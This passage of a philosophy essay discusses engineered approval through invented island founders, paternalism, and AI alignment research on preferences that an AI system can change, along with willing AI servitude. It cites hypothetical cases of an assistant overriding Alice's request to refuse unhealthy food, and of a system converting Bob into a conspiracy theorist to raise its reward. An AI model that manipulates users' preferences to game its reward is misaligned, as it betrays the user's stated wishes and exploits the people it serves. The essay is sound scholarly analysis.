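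On the earlier figures for the Open upbringing, the survey is favourable 60% of the time, and the grandchildren then keep a way of life with an expected merit of 6.5. The other 40% of the time they switch to silence, which has an expected merit of 5, so the overall expected merit is 5.9. With the Engineered upbringing, the expected merit is 5 whatever the grandchildren do, because they learn nothing from the survey. The nurseries therefore lower expected merit by 0.9 points, even if endorsement has no value of its own.

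### The incentive to make people easy to please

On a constitutive view, founders can improve lives by changing either the conditions people live in or the people themselves, and changing the people may be easier. Suppose the founders have enough labour to build either a concert hall or a nursery. The hall would raise the merit of island life from 2 to 8 and average endorsement from 0.5 to 0.7. The nursery would leave merit at 2 but raise endorsement to 0.98. If we score lives by endorsement alone, as 10 times average endorsement, the hall produces lives worth 7 and the nursery lives worth 9.8. By merit alone, the scores are 8 and 2. Hybrid views limit how much manufactured endorsement can improve a life, but most still count it as some improvement.

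Parfit raised a similar problem for desire theories in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined giving someone a lifetime's supply of an addictive drug that brings no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning. If a person's life goes better the more of their desires are satisfied, the addiction improves it. Parfit pointed out that a theory can avoid this by counting only people's preferences about their lives as a whole, since most people would prefer a life without the addiction. But that doesn't help with the nurseries, which shape people's preferences about their lives as a whole.

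*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant with the same incentive. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing people's worries about health satisfies them more than encouraging them to eat well. So it soothes Alice and helps her order fast food. She ends up truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her when she made her original request.

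Nobody in these examples needs bad motives. Founders who wanted to benefit their descendants, and who believed that endorsement was what benefited them, would build the nursery. A historical condition that stopped engineered endorsement from counting would remove this incentive. But it shouldn't rule out every lesson in contentment. Parents on an island too cold for oranges help their children by teaching them to enjoy apples, and the children can judge the apples for themselves by tasting them.

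### Consent that comes afterwards

Philosophers of paternalism have long discussed people who interfere now and expect thanks later. In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin of the endorsement constraint) described parents' restrictions on a child as a wager that the child will come to see that the restrictions were wise. He called this future-oriented consent because it concerns what the child will come to welcome rather than what she welcomes now. A father who makes his daughter learn to swim loses the wager if she still thinks at thirty that the lessons were pointless.

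In *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), Rosemary Carter argued that consent given afterward can justify an interference. Without some limit, this would excuse anyone who made a victim grateful, so Carter excluded consent that the interference itself had distorted. Suppose a surgeon sets an unwilling patient's broken leg, and the patient thanks her once he can walk again. His thanks may count as consent, but they would not if she had also operated on his brain so that he would thank anyone for anything.

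Even undistorted approval may not be enough. For Simmons, approving of something is not consenting to it, whenever the approval arises. In Harman's example, a young mother is reasonably glad of a choice she shouldn't have made. But Carter's exclusion gives the patient some protection against the second operation, because he had values before the surgeon operated. If he had always wanted to walk, his thanks for the leg express a preference that the surgeon didn't create.

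An islander has no preferences that predate the founders' plan. Her upbringing shapes whether she approves of it or not. If every influence on her values counted as distortion, nothing she later said could justify what the founders did, but if no influence counted, the approval the nurseries produced would be enough to justify them.

Gerald Dworkin's idea of a wager still applies to her, because a wager requires some chance of losing. Founders who raise children in the Open way run a real risk that their grandchildren will condemn them, while founders who use the Engineered upbringing have settled the outcome in advance. Carter's exclusion also applies once a child is old enough to have preferences. If a six-year-old boy likes to be alone and his teachers condition him to crave company, we can compare his later gratitude with what he wanted before the conditioning.

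Other objections to influence don't depend on earlier preferences. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) lists reasons why influencing someone may be unethical. One is lack of consent, which founders can't remedy because there is nobody to ask. But they can address several others. They could publish their manual instead of keeping their methods secret, teach by argument instead of bypassing people's reason, and ask themselves honestly whether the singing serves their own interests or those of the people they influence.

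### Preferences that an AI system can change

Carroll and colleagues model the problem of choosing between preferences mathematically. They start with a Markov decision process, a common way to represent an AI system's task. It consists of possible states of the world, actions the system can take, the probability that each action will lead to each new state, and a reward function that scores every step. The goal is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward. They add the cognitive states the user might be in, which include preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the user from one cognitive state to another.

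In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, two exposures total 0 and three total +100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Yet the system should never show him conspiracy theories by the original Bob's scores, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, and should always show him them by the converted Bob's scores.

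Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The choice between Choir Island and Quiet Island is ambiguous in the same way. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same mathematics could describe a story in which the influence seems desirable, such as one where Bob is a boy who hates his first music lesson and then never wants to stop. Whatever makes music lessons better than conspiracy theories must therefore be something other than the numbers, which is awkward for anyone who thinks only people's attitudes matter.

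The paper compares eight notions of what an AI system should aim at when preferences change.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Often rewards changing the person |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
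| Natural shifts reward | The evaluations the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if preferences develop as they would have without the system | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking only one step ahead | Less capable, and can still influence people |
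| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Judging everything by a person's initial preferences can lead to a life the person hates, even though it may seem the safest choice. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Derek, an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it and score each step of his new life at −10. An assistant that went by his initial preferences would still make him a poet and keep him one.

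Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the allowed policies, it selects one that can't be improved under one reward function without doing worse under another. It would allow a tutor to change a pupil's mind if the pupil would approve under both the old and the new preferences. In Bob's case, it allows only inaction. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either allow only unambiguously good influence, which often means doing nothing, or decide which influence is acceptable and risk being wrong.

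In the model, planning for the distant future can also strengthen the incentive to make people easy to please. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for a simple case with two cognitive states and an irreversible change from one to the other. A system that maximizes real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will make the change if the person's long-run average reward would be higher after it than it could ever be without it. Suppose that converting the islanders to cheaper tastes lost 1,000 points once and then gained 2 points a year. Founders would convert them if they planned for a thousand years, but not if they planned for a century. Planning for a shorter time isn't a reliable remedy, because a system that looks only one step ahead is rewarded for clickbait and doesn't account for the trust that clickbait destroys.

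Several of the eight notions are of little use to founders. Nobody on the island has initial preferences, or any current preferences for a myopic planner to satisfy. Natural shifts, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all compare a policy with inaction, but no way of bringing up children counts as doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define, and recommend more caution where it is. The founders could still use real-time or final reward, but both encourage them to make people easy to please. They could also choose a privileged set of preferences, but they would then have to decide which preferences are worth having.

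In later work, *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems inevitably help form what people want, so designers should regulate how preferences develop over time. They distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. For Alice, this would mean giving separate weight to her craving for fast food and her commitment to her health. They want preferences to develop in ways that are coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in knowledge, protected from manipulation and empowering.

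Kanwal and Tran sensibly don't rely on endorsement alone. An Engineered islander's preferences would develop coherently, and she would endorse them at every stage. A critic who objected to her upbringing would have to appeal to Kanwal and Tran's requirements about knowledge and manipulation. Those requirements need standards of their own, so someone still has to make the difficult judgments that Carroll and colleagues describe.

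Users could make some of those judgments themselves. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls attention to people's preferences about how their preferences form. Bob might be willing to change his mind after reading good evidence but not after a month of videos picked to keep him watching. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model can't express such preferences directly. Adding them to the model would help Bob, who can state his before the system influences him, but it would help the islanders much less, because the founders will already have influenced any preferences the islanders state.

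### Servants who want to serve

A company that built AI systems with desires could choose both the systems' work and their attitude to it, much as the founders choose both a way of life and the people who will judge it. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) defends building artificial persons who want to do tasks that people find unpleasant. He imagines a robot that finds the look and smell of clean laundry as rewarding as humans find an orgasm. On his account, only someone who works against their will is a slave, so this robot is not one, but it would be slavery to make the robot continue if it reasoned its way out of wanting to do laundry.

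For Petersen, the robot's willingness separates servitude from slavery. He doesn't treat its enthusiasm as evidence that laundry is worth living for. He thinks a passion for laundry is no more arbitrary than the human taste for tea. But he considers it plainly wrong to change the desires of someone who already exists.

A critic could object that a life of laundry is poorer than one with friendship and philosophy. Petersen replies that building the robot adds a contented life to the world rather than turning a philosopher into a launderer, and that it is hard to say why this makes the world worse. He concedes that his reply raises an unsolved problem. If adding such lives is permissible, it is hard to avoid what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that some enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives.

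In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that the main objection to AI servitude, that the servants' autonomy is impaired, applies even when they serve willingly. To make the case as favourable to servitude as he can, he imagines AI servants who are joyful, free to leave, never required to act immorally, and have wanted to serve from the beginning. Even so, they want to vacuum only because some human wants a clean floor, and Bales thinks that people whose every aim derives from someone else's hardly govern themselves. He compares them to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who always buys the clothes and invites the guests that her husband prefers.

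Bales's second objection is about how the servants came to have their desires. Everyone's desires have outside causes, but the makers of these servants picked desires that would be useful to the makers. If Petersen's robot loves laundry for its own sake and would wash clothes that nobody needed, the first objection doesn't apply to it, but the second still does. Bales also suggests that the servants' happiness might be a further harm because it doesn't fit their situation. Hurka might likewise say that it is the wrong response.

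Bales rejects the principle that an act is wrong only if it leaves someone worse off. That principle could be used to argue that the servants have no complaint, since they would never have existed without the plan for servitude. The founders could argue the same about the islanders. But a husband who secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier may wrong her even if she is no worse off. Bales also cites Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery. Most people would condemn them even if the child's life was better than no life at all.

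Bales suspects that a being whose goals were chosen by its creator can still be autonomous if the creator has its flourishing in mind and leaves it substantial freedom to decide, on reflection, how to flourish. The Open founders could meet both conditions. The Engineered founders fail the second even if they meant well, because they settled in advance what reflection would conclude. Bales claims that impairing autonomy gives us strong reasons against creating willing servants, but other reasons could outweigh them.

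Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, worry that if AI servants cheerfully endorsed their role, even when it meant sacrificing themselves, makers who profited from them might conclude that nothing was wrong. They argue that any AI system that deserves as much moral consideration as a human should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its makers might impose. The servants' cheerfulness is poor evidence that they have self-respect or this freedom.

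Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, goes further and argues that a servant's wholehearted approval may be part of the problem. He discusses a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that recommends itself to diners as steak and cheerfully goes off to shoot itself. Its eagerness perhaps makes the scene more disturbing, because the cow doesn't see that its life is worth more than a meal. Schwitzgebel argues that failing to recognize other people's moral worth is a serious fault, and that it would be odd if everyone's worth mattered except one's own. On this view, a servant that doesn't recognize its own worth is making a similar mistake, even if it delights in serving.

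Schwitzgebel grants that classical utilitarians will probably disagree, since a world full of delighted servants contains much pleasure and very little suffering. Petersen, who is a utilitarian, could also propose a robot that loves laundry but knows its own worth and leaves if its employer mistreats it. Schwitzgebel accepts that people can do humble work with self-respect, and describes a man who has happily tidied a university cafeteria since the 1980s. So he and Petersen might agree about that robot if it had also had time to explore other values. But its employer couldn't rely on it to always put human interests first, and that reliability is a large part of why anyone would want such a servant.

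Builders who rely on complaints to discover mistakes could also miss the ones nobody objects to. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that much moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested. But people could design digital minds that never complained and genuinely enjoyed a form of servitude that was still bad. The Engineered founders have done something similar, since islanders who love the choirs will not protest against them.

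Some founders will not know which view of endorsement is right. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend that AI designers with similar uncertainty avoid anything that would be heinous by the standards of any reasonable moral theory with substantial support among experts. This advice counts against engineering approval, which many theories of autonomy condemn, and against founding a free but miserable island, which utilitarians condemn. Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that such caution is much less useful when every option might be terrible. They think it suits AI partly because nobody has to create AI systems that deserve human rights. The founders can likewise choose not to settle the island, but someone has to raise any children who are already there.
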